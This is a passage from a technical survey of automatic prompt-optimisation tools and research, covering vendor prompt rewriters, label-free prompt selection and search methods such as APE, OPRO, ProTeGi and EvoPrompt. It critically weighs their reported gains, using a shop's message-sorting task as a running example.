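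AWS's *Improve the performance of your Generative AI applications with Prompt Optimization* (2024) demonstrates this on a task much like the shop's. The prompt instructs a model to read a customer-service transcript and choose whether to wait for the customer, assign an agent or escalate the case. AWS ran the rewritten prompt on a transcript and got the right answer in the right format.

AWS also reported improvements on three public benchmarks: 18% on summarisation, 8% on continuing a dialogue and 22% on function calling, where the model selects a piece of software to run and fills in its inputs. It did not publish how many test examples it used or the scores before and after, and its table of sample prompts seems to swap the dialogue and function-calling tasks.

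The original summarisation prompt specified "an extremely short abstract", and the rewritten version specified one or two sentences. The benchmark's reference summaries are each a single sentence, and the metric counts pairs of consecutive words that the model's summary shares with the reference. Part of the 18% gain may therefore come from stating the length more exactly. That helps anyone who wants one sentence, but a developer whose prompt already specifies the length should expect a smaller gain.

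A rewrite can also add new requirements. AWS's rewritten function-calling prompt includes an instruction, absent from the original, to enclose the final response in a pair of tags. If a rewrite added a similar line to the shop's prompt, the shop's second program would reject every answer.

In May 2024, Anthropic's *Generate better prompts in the developer console* announced a tool that produces a prompt template from a developer's description of a task. In July, *Evaluate prompts in the developer console* announced automatically generated test cases and a side-by-side comparison of outputs. A later tool, the prompt improver, takes an existing prompt, adds instructions to reason step by step, organises the text with XML tags and puts any examples into a standard format. It can also write the first words of the model's reply to enforce the output format.

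The Decoder's *Anthropic adds Claude-powered prompt optimizer to its AI development console* reported that the improver raised accuracy on a classification test by 30% in Anthropic's testing. Dataconomy reported that in another test, Claude kept to the word limit in all its summaries of ten Wikipedia articles. Ten is too few to establish reliability, because a prompt that broke the limit one time in ten would still pass ten in a row about 35% of the time. Anthropic cautions that the improved prompts produce longer and slower responses, and suggests simpler prompts where speed or cost matters. Current models are likely to gain little from the instructions to reason step by step.

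Both companies have kept these services running. AWS's user guide still described the "Optimize" button in August 2026. In May 2026, Anthropic's *I've been using other large language models (LLMs) to power my product* still recommended the improver to customers switching to Claude. Anthropic has also offered a version of the improver that other software can call, but only as a closed research preview with a weaker commitment to long-term support.

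The Decoder's *Amazon adds automatic prompt optimization to its Bedrock AI service* noted that OpenAI also had a prompt rewriter, and that it was unclear how OpenAI's or Anthropic's tool assessed whether a prompt had improved. In its writer's experience, such tools could add structure or an occasional detail but often fell short on carefully built prompts with many examples.

A rewriter that receives only a prompt and the name of a model has no examples on which to test its rewrite. It can apply general knowledge, such as the kind of formatting that suits Claude, and this may well help a weak draft. But if the shop's old prompt sorts 90 messages in 100 correctly, the new one might sort 94 correctly, or it might sort 85 because it no longer treats a lost parcel as a refund when the customer asks for money. The shop could not tell which by reading the new prompt. Nor could it tell from a vendor's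 average gain on public benchmarks, since the shop has different messages and a different starting prompt. It would have to run both prompts on messages with known answers.

AWS now makes much the same argument in *Migrate your prompts to new models and optimize them on Amazon Bedrock*, which warns that without known right answers to check against, a team cannot tell whether a different output is a worse one. Its remedy is a second tool, which AWS announced in May 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock introduces new advanced prompt optimization and migration tool*. The developer has to supply example inputs as well as a prompt. The tool runs the prompt on those inputs, scores the responses, rewrites the prompt and repeats, for up to five models at once. It then reports scores, estimated costs and response times for the original and final prompts. AWS's guide lists this tool alongside the one-click version,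 so a developer can still choose to have a prompt rewritten without a test.

The new tool does not guarantee a sound test either. A developer doesn't have to supply the right answers, and can instead describe the desired qualities in a sentence or two and have another language model do the scoring. The input file also has only one field for examples, so the developer has to keep a separate test set.

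### Suggestions for responsible prompts

A tool can also recommend single sentences and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. *Can LLMs Recommend More Responsible Prompts?* (De Santana, Berger and colleagues, 2025) presents an IBM system that suggests adding sentences that promote values such as diversity and removing harmful ones. It makes these suggestions while the user is still writing the prompt.

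The system uses more than 2,000 sentences, which the researchers grouped by social value and separated into positive and harmful ones. To suggest an addition, it uses an embedding model to compare the last sentence of the user's prompt with the average of each positive group. If the similarity is above roughly 0.3, it offers up to five sentences from that group whose similarity to the user's sentence is between about 0.3 and 0.6. The upper limit is there to avoid suggesting something the prompt already contains. To suggest removals, the system compares every sentence of the prompt with the harmful groups and flags those with a similarity above about 0.5.

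De Santana and colleagues compared this system with language models on 40 prompts that their team had written to challenge it. Three team members judged every suggestion and settled disagreements by discussion. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are high only if most suggestions are right and few necessary ones are missing.

| System | Additions | Removals |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's recommender | 0.591 | 0.500 |
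| Granite 13B | 0.655 | 0.100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.261 | 0.182 |
| Merlinite 7B | 0.311 | 0.000 |
| Merlinite 7B, fine-tuned | 0.933 | 0.000 |
| Granite 7B, fine-tuned | 0.933 | 0.160 |

The recommender did best on removals and took only about a twentieth of a second per request. The fine-tuned models scored 0.933 on additions, but their extra training examples included the test prompts and suggestions that the judges had approved, so the comparison is not fair. Granite 13B, which had no such advantage, also beat the recommender on additions. All the rival models were small and open, so stronger ones might do better on both tasks.

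Accuracy is a misleading measure of the removals, because most of the prompts had nothing to remove. The fine-tuned Merlinite model was 77.5% accurate without making a single correct suggestion, so the recommender's 85% is less impressive than it looks. De Santana and colleagues also scored only the suggestions, not the answers a model gave once a user had accepted them.

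## Can the type of task tell a tool which prompt to use?

Recommending prompts by task relies on the assumption that wording which works for one task will suit others of the same type. Some methods use the task type only to narrow down which prompts to test, while at the other extreme it determines the prompt, which the developer receives untested.

### Looking up candidates and testing them

Amazon filed a patent application for the more cautious approach in December 2022. Zha, Ballesteros Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Prompt Recommendations for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, describe a method with four steps:

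1. A developer requests a prompt for a language task that an already trained model will perform.
2. The system works out which class of task it is.
3. It selects candidate prompts from a collection for that class.
4. It evaluates the results that the candidates produce and recommends a prompt.

For the shop, such a system might recognise a classification task, fetch 20 classification prompts and try each one on the shop's messages. If the system misidentifies the type of task, or if the type has little to do with which prompt works, the candidates will be worse than they could have been, though the evaluation should still rule out the worst of them. Amazon's patent application isn't evidence that the idea helps, because an application doesn't have to show that an invention beats the alternatives.

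Much depends on how the system evaluates prompts in the last step. It can count correct answers if the messages are labelled, but otherwise it needs some other sign that a prompt is working.

### Choosing a prompt without labels

One possible sign is how decisively the model answers. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, pick the prompt template with the highest mutual information between the inputs and the model's answers. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a template $\theta$ and $N$ unlabelled inputs, the estimate is

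$$I_\theta = H\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(Y \mid f_\theta(x_i))\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(P(Y \mid f_\theta(x_i))\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the template with the input $x_i$ filled in, and $P(Y \mid f_\theta(x_i))$ is the probability the model gives each possible answer. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The first term is large when the answers across all inputs are spread over the options, and the second is small when, for each input, one answer gets most of the probability.

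If one of the shop's prompts makes the model answer "delivery" to every message with complete certainty, both terms are zero, so the prompt scores zero. A prompt also scores zero if the model always gives the three categories equal probability, because both terms are then about 1.58 bits and cancel out. If the model sorts the messages confidently, with a third in each category, the prompt scores about 1.58, the maximum. It would score the same if the model called every refund a delivery and every delivery a refund. The formula doesn't use the correct answers, so the score can't show whether the model is following the shop's rule about lost parcels.

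The method works because confident answers are more often correct. Sorensen and colleagues wrote 20 templates for each of eight datasets and tested them on 500 inputs per dataset. With the largest version of GPT-3, the chosen template beat the average template on all eight datasets and was the best of the 20 on three. On average, it closed 90% of the gap between the average accuracy and the best. With only a handful of examples, the method chose better templates than counting correct answers on the same examples, which requires labels. With more examples, counting correct answers often chose better templates.

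The method did poorly where no template worked well. On a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the best template reached only 54% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. The experiments covered only answers that could be identified from the model's first token, which excludes summaries and translations. Sorensen and colleagues warn that high mutual information does not guarantee accuracy.

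*Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with several similar ones on 13 datasets, with 100 prompts for each. All the existing methods were roughly variants of mutual information, and none was consistently the best. Two of them chose prompts that did worse on average than prompts picked at random. The best existing method reached 88% of the F1 score of the best available prompt, and a new method combining parts of the existing ones reached 95%.

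Yang and colleagues left out datasets in which one label dominates. A shop may well have such data, for example if nine in ten of its messages are about deliveries. The formula would then favour the wrong prompts, because it would score a prompt that sorted these messages correctly lower than one that spread them evenly across the labels with the same confidence.

Newer methods replace the probabilities with another language model's judgments, which also lets them handle longer answers. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model to compare prompts in pairs, and concentrates a limited number of comparisons on the most informative pairs. It found better prompts than other label-free methods on a set of reasoning tasks and a set of search questions. However, the judge may be inconsistent, ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. *UPA* (2026) therefore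 separates the search for new prompts from the final choice among them.

### Composing a prompt from a description

*Automatic Prompt Generation via Adaptive Selection of Prompting Techniques* (Ikenoue, Tashiro and Kuroyanagi, 2025) relies much more heavily on the task type. Its system needs only a description of the task, not examples or a draft prompt.

The system first builds a table that links types of task to prompting techniques. The researchers run the names and descriptions of known tasks through an embedding model, and a standard clustering algorithm groups similar tasks. The algorithm tries different numbers of groups and keeps the number that separates the tasks most cleanly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then describes what the tasks in each group have in common and picks three or four techniques for that group from a list of about 15.

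Every cluster gets a persona, an emotional cue and a reasoning technique, such as making a plan before carrying it out. Gemini may add one more, such as an instruction to ignore irrelevant details. When a user describes a new task, the system finds the cluster with the most similar description and gives its techniques to Gemini, which writes the prompt. The prompt for a set of arithmetic puzzles gives the model the role of a "distinguished Professor of Formal Logic and Symbolic Computation", followed by instructions to analyse the difficulties, make a plan and write a full solution.

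The system uses Gemini to match techniques to clusters, but never measures whether a technique works for a cluster. Every prompt must also include a persona and an emotional cue, so part of each prompt barely depends on the task.

Ikenoue and colleagues tested the prompts on 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the questions, and the researchers averaged ten runs. They compared their prompts with the benchmark's own and with prompts from Anthropic's generator. Their headline scores leave out answers in the wrong format, but they also published scores that count those answers as wrong. The last row of the table averages these stricter scores over the 22 tasks other than Object Counting.

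| Average accuracy (%) | Benchmark's prompts | Anthropic's generator | Ikenoue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly formatted answers left out | 23.9 | 24.7 | 28.0 |
| Badly formatted answers counted as wrong | 23.6 | 24.0 | 26.6 |
| Same, without Object Counting | 24.2 | 24.6 | 24.6 |

The Object Counting task is to work out how many items somebody has after a long list of gains and losses, with other people's belongings mixed in. Accuracy rose from 10.8% with the benchmark's prompt to 70.0% with the system's. Tracking each step could plausibly produce a gain this large, but this one task accounts for almost all of the system's overall advantage under strict scoring.

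The long prompts gave lower accuracy than the benchmark's prompts on ten of the 23 tasks, even with badly formatted answers left out. On Geometric Shapes, where the model must recognise a figure from its coordinates, accuracy dropped from 33.6% to 17.6%. The long prompts also led to more unusable answers, some of which hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion. On a set of logic puzzles, 19% of answers had the wrong format, compared with 1% for the benchmark's short prompt.

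Even the gain on Object Counting doesn't show that matching techniques to the task helped, because Ikenoue and colleagues did not try the techniques from one cluster on the tasks of another. If the mismatched techniques had worked equally well, the task type would have contributed nothing. The researchers also tailored the table to this benchmark and acknowledge that it may not carry over to other areas.

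### Does the best technique depend on the task?

The experiment by Krazius and colleagues comes closer to testing the assumption. Besides their simple prompt search, they tried two ways of using labelled examples. One put 100, 200 or 300 fixed demonstrations in every prompt. The other stored the same number of examples and retrieved the five most similar to each new question. GPT-4o-mini again answered the questions in all six test sets. The table shows the base prompt's accuracy and the best result for each technique, whatever number of examples produced it.

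| Dataset | Base prompt | Fixed demonstrations | Retrieved examples | Prompt search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 54.5 | 62.5 | 66.0 | 56.0 |
| Logical fallacies | 78.0 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 77.5 |
| Following directions | 66.5 | 71.5 | 68.0 | 69.0 |
| Yes/no questions on a passage | 90.0 | 88.5 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| Social situations | 77.5 | 78.0 | 78.5 | 79.0 |
| Fact checking | 80.5 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 81.5 |

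No technique was best on all six datasets, and averages across them ranged from 74.0% to 78.3% depending on the technique and the number of examples. Krazius and colleagues conclude that developers should choose techniques to suit the task, but their own statistics weaken that advice. They compared the best configuration with the runner-up on each dataset that had a single winner, and none of the eight differences was statistically significant, so the pattern of winners could easily be due to chance.

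However, these tests do not show that the techniques are equally good. Half of them compared two versions of the same technique, such as 200 and 300 fixed demonstrations. None tested the largest gaps. One of these, the 11.5 points between the base prompt and retrieved examples in mathematics, may well be real.

For a toolmaker, the more useful comparison is between choosing by task and using one good default. Retrieving from 300 stored examples averaged 78.3% when used on every dataset. Choosing the best configuration for each dataset would have averaged 79.75%. That is only 1.4 points higher, and some of the gain is luck, because it comes from picking the highest of ten scores each time. Most of the improvement over the base prompt's 74.5% came from having labelled examples, which a task description can't provide. Most kinds of reasoning also had only one dataset, so a technique that suited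 the fallacy questions might not suit other logic problems.

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for links between wording and task type in the records of automatic optimisers. They collected almost 20,000 pairs of consecutive prompts from three optimisers, five models and 11 benchmarks, and noted how accuracy changed within each pair. Their main analysis used 2,095 pairs from DSPy. GPT-4o scored each prompt on 12 features, such as clarity and the amount of irrelevant information. Gong and Wen then checked whether an increase in each feature was associated with higher or lower accuracy in five groups of tasks.

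That made 60 tests, of which about three would pass the usual significance threshold by chance. Eleven passed, but only two remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Both were in the sequential reasoning group, where more irrelevant information was associated with a loss of 6.0 percentage points, and more instructions to monitor one's own reasoning with a gain of 6.2.

Both results come from a single dataset, in which the model has to join the last letters of several words, so they are weak evidence about sequential reasoning in general. Gong and Wen also treat word count as a rough proxy for irrelevant information, but in the same group longer prompts were associated with a gain of 9.7 points, which fits poorly with the first result.

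A separate analysis of inserted phrases found two more results that remained significant after correction. Phrases such as "make sure to" were associated with lower accuracy in mathematics, though mostly because of one of the two datasets. Requests to be brief or simple were associated with drops of 9.9 and 7.1 points on the two logic datasets. The logic result comes closest in the study to a rule for a type of task, because the effect was similar in size on both datasets.

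It is still an association, because the optimisers did not choose their edits at random. An optimiser tends to add instructions after a prompt has failed, so a search that is going badly may produce both the extra instructions and the low scores. Gong and Wen weighted the pairs to balance differences they had recorded, such as the length of the earlier prompt and its room for improvement, but they could not do this for the search history, which they had not measured. Optimisers also change several things at once, so an effect attributed to one phrase may come from another edit.

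In the optimisers' records, prompts with step-by-step wording had slightly lower accuracy in mathematics, though the difference was not significant. But when Gong and Wen added a structured step-by-step instruction to a prompt for a small Qwen model, the model's accuracy on 25 school mathematics problems rose from 28% to 60%.

They also combined their estimates into a score for how well each type of task responds to optimisation. When they tried to predict results for a type they had left out, they did worse than guessing. Five types are too few for a firm conclusion, but a tool that selects prompts by task would need to make this kind of prediction.

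### Where step-by-step instructions help

The evidence on one instruction, to reason step by step before answering, is much stronger. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers that tested this instruction, known as chain-of-thought prompting, against asking for the answer directly. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points for symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. For all other categories together, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

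Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets had similar results. Step-by-step prompts helped a great deal on mathematics problems but made little or no difference on questions about common sense or reading comprehension. They also did not help on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, although the name of the task, "multi-step question answering", suggests that they would.

Sprague and colleagues found that the instruction mainly helps a model carry out calculations and other symbolic operations, and helps less with deciding which operations to perform. Results were better still when the model wrote a formal plan and a separate solver executed it. For a task that consists of calculation, a tool might therefore help more by recommending a solver than by adding a sentence to the prompt.

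The type of task can predict whether an instruction will help, but only if the label captures the property that determines this. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, up to 95% of the gain from step-by-step instructions came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. A tool would therefore choose better by checking whether a question needs calculation than by labelling all of MMLU "question answering". The shop's messages need no calculation, so a step-by-step instruction would probably make each request slower and more expensive without improving the sorting.

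This rule has quickly become less useful, because newer models reason without being told to. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites another study by Meincke and colleagues in which explicit step-by-step prompts gave reasoning models minimal benefit. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) suggests that such prompts may even interfere with how a specialised model tends to reason. That is plausible, but the paper's example of a mathematics model solving a problem without such a prompt shows only that the prompt was unnecessary.

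The results of Ariel and colleagues suggest that the tasks that benefit most from a step-by-step prompt have changed too. Mathematics had been one of the clearest cases for such a prompt, but Qwen4-Max gained little from it on competition mathematics and only 1.4 points on school mathematics, compared with 8.0 on a mixture of logic and language tasks. When asked for the answer alone, the model still wrote at length on 76% of the school mathematics questions but only 39% of the mixed ones, so a step-by-step prompt had little left to add in mathematics.

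## How does a program search for a better prompt?

The type of task only weakly predicts which prompt will work, so some tools search for a prompt using the developer's own examples. A proposer model writes new candidate prompts, and the methods differ mainly in what that model is given. It may be given examples of the task, earlier prompts with their scores, or the task model's mistakes under the current prompt.

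### The goal and the budget

A developer wants a prompt that will work on inputs that have not arrived yet. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, write this goal as

$$\rho^\star = \arg\max_{\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{(Q,A)}\big[f(\rho, Q, A)\big]$$

This resembles *SPEAR*'s formula, but it replaces the average over the developer's examples with the expected value, $\mathbb{E}$, of the score $f$ over all possible pairs of an input $Q$ and its right answer $A$. For the shop, that is the share of all future messages that the prompt $\rho$ would sort correctly. Nobody can measure the expected value directly, so a search estimates it with the average score on a validation set.

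With a fixed budget of rollouts, a larger validation set makes each score more accurate but means the program can try fewer prompts. With 3,000 rollouts, the shop could test 50 prompts on 60 messages each, or 10 prompts on 300. The program also calls the proposer model in addition to these rollouts. These calls are far fewer but often go to a more expensive model.

Most methods use some version of this loop:

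1. The proposer model writes candidate prompts, starting from a seed prompt or a few examples.
2. The program runs the task model on validation examples under each candidate and computes the target metric.
3. It keeps the best candidates and discards the rest.
4. It uses the survivors to produce new candidates, and stops when the budget runs out or the scores no longer improve.

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares searching for a better prompt to searching for a good neural-network design, where the options are also separate alternatives. A program can't move a prompt slightly in the right direction and expect a slightly better score, as it could with a number. Sclar and colleagues' experiments with formatting showed that small changes can have erratic effects.

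### Earlier methods and why text replaced them

The first automatic searches used more than scores. *AutoPrompt* (2020) adds a few "trigger" tokens to the prompt, which begin as blanks. It then estimates which tokens would help most in each position from the model's gradient, which measures how small changes to the input would affect the probability of the right answers. Shortlisting tokens this way takes about as much computation as running the model once forwards and once backwards, far less than trying every token in the vocabulary.

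Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, used prompts made of numbers instead of words. These "soft prompts" take the form the model uses internally to represent tokens. Training adjusts these numbers but not the model's weights. On versions of T5 with billions of parameters, soft prompts worked as well as retraining the whole model.

A third approach, reinforcement learning, rewards a program for choosing tokens that lead to good answers. The strongest prompts that *RLPrompt* (2022) found were incoherent, but they also worked on models other than the one used in the search. Its experiments covered models such as GPT-2 but not the much larger GPT-3.

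These methods became less practical as developers turned to models available only through an API, an interface that typically accepts and returns text. An API may not provide gradients, and Zhou and colleagues add that gradients take more computation as models grow. *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also objects that soft prompts are hard to interpret. Similarly, *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) says that reinforcement learning can produce incomprehensible text and may need low-level access to the model.

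A search that writes ordinary sentences avoids both problems. It needs only the model's answers, and the shop's staff can read the result. If a new prompt sends messages about lost parcels to the wrong team, the staff can find the faulty line and correct it.

### Ranking a batch of guesses

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a method from Zhou and colleagues, works without a seed prompt. It shows a language model a few input-output pairs and asks what instruction could have produced them. The shop might supply five old messages with the labels that staff gave them, and the model might guess "Name the department that should handle this message". APE collects a batch of these guesses and scores them all on a small sample of the training data. It then scores those that do well on further samples, and only the last few on the whole set, so it uses few rollouts on bad guesses.

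The original test of APE used InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, on 24 short language tasks. APE's prompts had an average accuracy of 0.810 over the middle half of the scores, compared with 0.749 for prompts written by people. On every task, they also beat a version of the method that used the model's guess without comparing alternatives. That version resembles a one-click rewriting service, which also returns a prompt without testing it.

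APE can run further rounds by asking for paraphrases of the best prompts. This raised the general quality of the candidates, but the top score usually stayed about the same, so Zhou and colleagues left these rounds out by default. For example, if none of the guesses for the shop includes a rule about lost parcels, paraphrasing them won't add one.

### Showing the proposer earlier scores

Google DeepMind's OPRO, described by Yang, Wang and colleagues in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), shows the proposer the 20 best prompts so far, in ascending order of score. It adds three sample problems and asks for a new prompt that scores as high as possible. At each step, OPRO requests eight new prompts, scores them and updates the list. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), a follow-up on the limits of small models as proposers, includes part of such a list, in which "The answer is" scores 51 and "Let's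 solve the problem" scores 72.

The best-known result is on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Google's PaLM 2-L solved 71.8% of them when its answer began with "Let's think step by step." and 80.2% with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." The search found the second phrase at step 107, but most of the gain came by step six, when it had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3% on the test set. A full run of 200 steps, with eight prompts per step and about 260 training problems, takes more than 400,000 rollouts.

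That version of PaLM 2-L had not been trained to follow instructions, which may explain why a short phrase mattered so much. On text-bison, a related model that had been, the human-written prompt "Let's think step by step." scored 64.4%, and a prompt found by APE scored 65.6%. Yang and colleagues tried four proposer models, whose best prompts scored between 62.7% and 68.5%. Two of the four searches failed to beat the human-written prompt. The scores from these searches are also biased upward, because for each pair of models the published table lists the prompt that did best on the test set.

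Repeated rounds seem to be worthwhile because the proposer can see how earlier prompts scored. When Yang and colleagues requested 50 prompts at once, with no feedback between them, none beat the seed, "Let's solve the problem". Results were also worse when the scores were left out of the list. In APE's extra rounds, the proposer had only a good prompt to paraphrase and no weaker ones to compare it with.

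### Criticising the errors

A score shows that one prompt did better than another, but not why. Pryzant and colleagues' method, ProTeGi, gives the proposer the mistakes themselves. Suppose the shop's seed prompt asks for one of the three categories as JSON but has no rule about lost parcels. On 60 validation messages, the task model gets 42 right, or 70%. One round might then go as follows:

1. The program runs the seed on a separate batch of labelled training messages and picks four that the model sorted wrongly. One is "It never came, I want my money back", which the model called a delivery and staff had labelled a refund.
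2. It sends the prompt and the four errors to the proposer and asks for four reasons why the prompt could have failed. One reason is that the prompt doesn't say which category applies when a customer with a missing parcel asks for money.
3. For each reason, it asks the proposer for a prompt that fixes the problem.
4. It asks for two paraphrases of each of the four new prompts. That makes 12 candidates, from which it draws eight at random to limit the cost.
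5. It runs the eight candidates on the 60 validation messages. Under the best one, which treats any request for money back as a refund, the model gets 48 right, or 80%.

Scoring the candidates takes 8 × 60 = 480 calls to the task model. The proposer takes only 13 calls: one for the reasons, four for the new prompts and eight for the paraphrases. The first round also includes 60 validation calls for the seed, and every round takes some calls to find errors on the training messages.

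The winner's 80% is probably a little too high, because the program picked the top score out of eight. Despite the net gain of six messages, the new prompt may also get some messages wrong that the old one got right. With a cruder candidate prompt, the model might choose "refund" whenever a message mentions money, which would correct the errors on lost parcels but send a question about payment details to the wrong team.

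If the program keeps only the winner, the next round takes another 480 calls. ProTeGi keeps the best four prompts, a technique called beam search, because a runner-up may lead to a better prompt later. Four prompts with eight successors each produce 32 candidates, and testing them all on 60 messages would take 1,920 calls.

To reduce this cost, ProTeGi treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who wants to find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. At step $t$, one version of the method tests the prompt $p$ with the highest value of

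$$Q_t(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(p)}}$$

$Q_t(p)$ is the prompt's estimated score so far, $N_t(p)$ is the number of examples the program has tried it on, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. Because that term is large for prompts with few tests, promising prompts get most of the examples, but a prompt that scored poorly at first by chance still gets tested again. On a task of detecting attempts to make a model break its own rules, this method reached an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 when the same budget of 50 tests per prompt was divided equally.

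Pryzant and colleagues tried ProTeGi on that task and three others: detecting hate speech, false statements and sarcasm. GPT-3.5 did the classification, and machine-learning engineers quickly drafted the seed prompts. F1 scores rose by 15.3% on average and by up to 31%, usually peaking after about three rounds. But each reported score is the best test result among the final four prompts, and a developer could not identify that prompt without using the test set. In a larger set of 12 repeated runs with a small budget, ProTeGi was one to five points more accurate than a search that only paraphrased prompts.

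Some criticisms lead to prompts for a different task. In the rule-breaking task, the model failed to flag a message that asked for child-grooming techniques "for my school project". ProTeGi then produced a prompt that checked whether a message was related to child grooming. The scoring step has to eliminate candidates like this, and it can do so only if the validation set contains enough other kinds of message.

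Newer methods keep the criticism but do less scoring. In *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026), the program first builds a pool of 100 prompts. To join the pool, a revised prompt only has to beat its parent on the small group of questions that led to the revision. It can then be revised further without being scored on the full validation set. Once the pool is complete, the program fully validates only 20 of the prompts and returns the best. For the shop, that would mean 1,200 validation rollouts instead of 6,000, although building the pool takes rollouts too.

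Zhou and Cheng tried two ways of choosing the 20 prompts to validate in full. One was random, and the other used a small neural network to predict which prompts would score well and favoured those unlike the ones already validated. On five benchmarks with two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the best gain over the seed prompt was 11.22 points, and neither method was consistently better. At least one of them beat GEPA, a recent optimiser, in seven of ten comparisons, using 20 full validations to GEPA's 30. Comparing two methods against one somewhat favours the pair, but the result suggests that a search doesn't need to validate every promising prompt.

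### What the criticism contributes

Pryzant and colleagues call each criticism a "gradient", by analogy with the signal that shows how to adjust a model's weights during training. TextGrad extends the analogy to chains of model calls. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the analogy holds. If criticisms work like gradients, criticisms based on wrong answers should make a prompt worse.

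Melcer and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert-level science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators. In some runs, they gave the proposer false "correct" answers, for example by adding a random number to the true result of a sum. This did not significantly lower accuracy on any of the three datasets. They think optimisation rarely draws a lesson from a particular question and mostly adds general advice, such as to reason in steps, avoid concluding "unknown" or keep the answer short enough to finish.

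Seeing the model's outputs still helped. Asking Claude to reword the prompt without changing its meaning produced no significant improvement. Asking it to improve the prompt without showing it any results helped on the science questions and the arithmetic. Criticism of the model's actual answers worked better than this on the arithmetic and the logic puzzles.

The finding about false answers is best supported for searches that adopt every revision without testing it. Melcer and colleagues ran those searches 30 times per setting, but ran searches with a validation step only five times per setting. Five runs gave them only a 12% chance of detecting even considerable harm from false answers.

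The effect of wrong labels also depends on the task. Claude can work out a sum even if its label is misleading, but it can learn the shop's rule about lost parcels only from the labels. If staff had labelled those messages inconsistently, Claude would probably learn the wrong rule from the criticisms, or none at all. Melcer and colleagues did not test this kind of task.

### Recombining prompts

Evolutionary methods maintain a varied population of prompts and mix them. Guo and colleagues' EvoPrompt starts with human-written and model-generated prompts. Its genetic version picks two parent prompts, with better ones more likely to be chosen, and asks GPT-3.5 to combine them and then alter some of the wording. Once there are as many new prompts as old ones, it keeps the better half of the combined set. If one of the shop's prompts has a good rule about lost parcels and another has a clear format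 instruction, the combined prompt may have both.

Another version borrows from differential evolution, a method for numerical problems. It finds the passages where two prompts differ, rewrites only those, and combines the result with the best prompt so far. The reasoning is that wording shared by two successful prompts probably helps and should stay.

Guo and colleagues tested EvoPrompt on 31 datasets. On a collection of hard reasoning tasks, the differential version improved on a standard step-by-step prompt by 3.5% on average and by up to 25%. With Alpaca, a small open model, it raised accuracy at classifying sentences as subjective or objective to 75.6%, from 49.8% with a human-written prompt, which was no better than guessing. On a set of customer reviews, EvoPrompt matched the human prompt's already high score of 91.4%.

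EvoPrompt's proposer is given the parent prompts but no examples of the task, so it depends on good starting prompts. When Yang and colleagues started it from two generic prompts on GSM8K, accuracy fell. On a different task with more specific starting prompts, the differential-evolution version found better ones, though its progress was less steady than OPRO's. Yang and colleagues developed OPRO, so they were testing a rival to their own method, but the explanation is plausible.

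*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) also evolves the instructions for changing prompts. Each member of the population has two task prompts and a "mutation prompt", such as "Make a variant of the prompt." The program draws two members, scores them on random batches of 100 training examples, and replaces the loser with an altered copy of the winner. It sometimes also alters the mutation prompt, so useful ways of rewriting can spread through the population.

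Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, compared with OPRO's 80.2%. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Promptbreeder applies its two task prompts in turn, which gives the model a second pass at each problem. The winning prompt was simply "SOLUTION". Developers can't always learn from a readable prompt, since this one gives no clue about why it works.

### Rewriting instructions or choosing demonstrations

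These methods concentrate on instructions. A search can also keep the instruction fixed and look for the best demonstrations to include with it. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, compared the two approaches on more than 20 difficult reasoning tasks, with a version of PaLM 2 as the task model.

Wan and colleagues made demonstrations from validation questions that the model had already answered correctly, paired with its own answers and any working. They then tested sets of three, kept the best set and tried swapping one demonstration at a time. Each search, for instructions or demonstrations, could make up to 32 passes through the validation set. The table shows average accuracy on the test questions.

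| Instruction (%) | No demonstrations | Three at random | Three chosen by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed: "Let's think step by step." | 60.3 | 66.9 | 72.9 |
| Found by OPRO | 63.0 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Found by APE | 65.0 | 69.1 | 76.3 |
| Found by ProTeGi | 68.1 | 70.8 | 77.3 |

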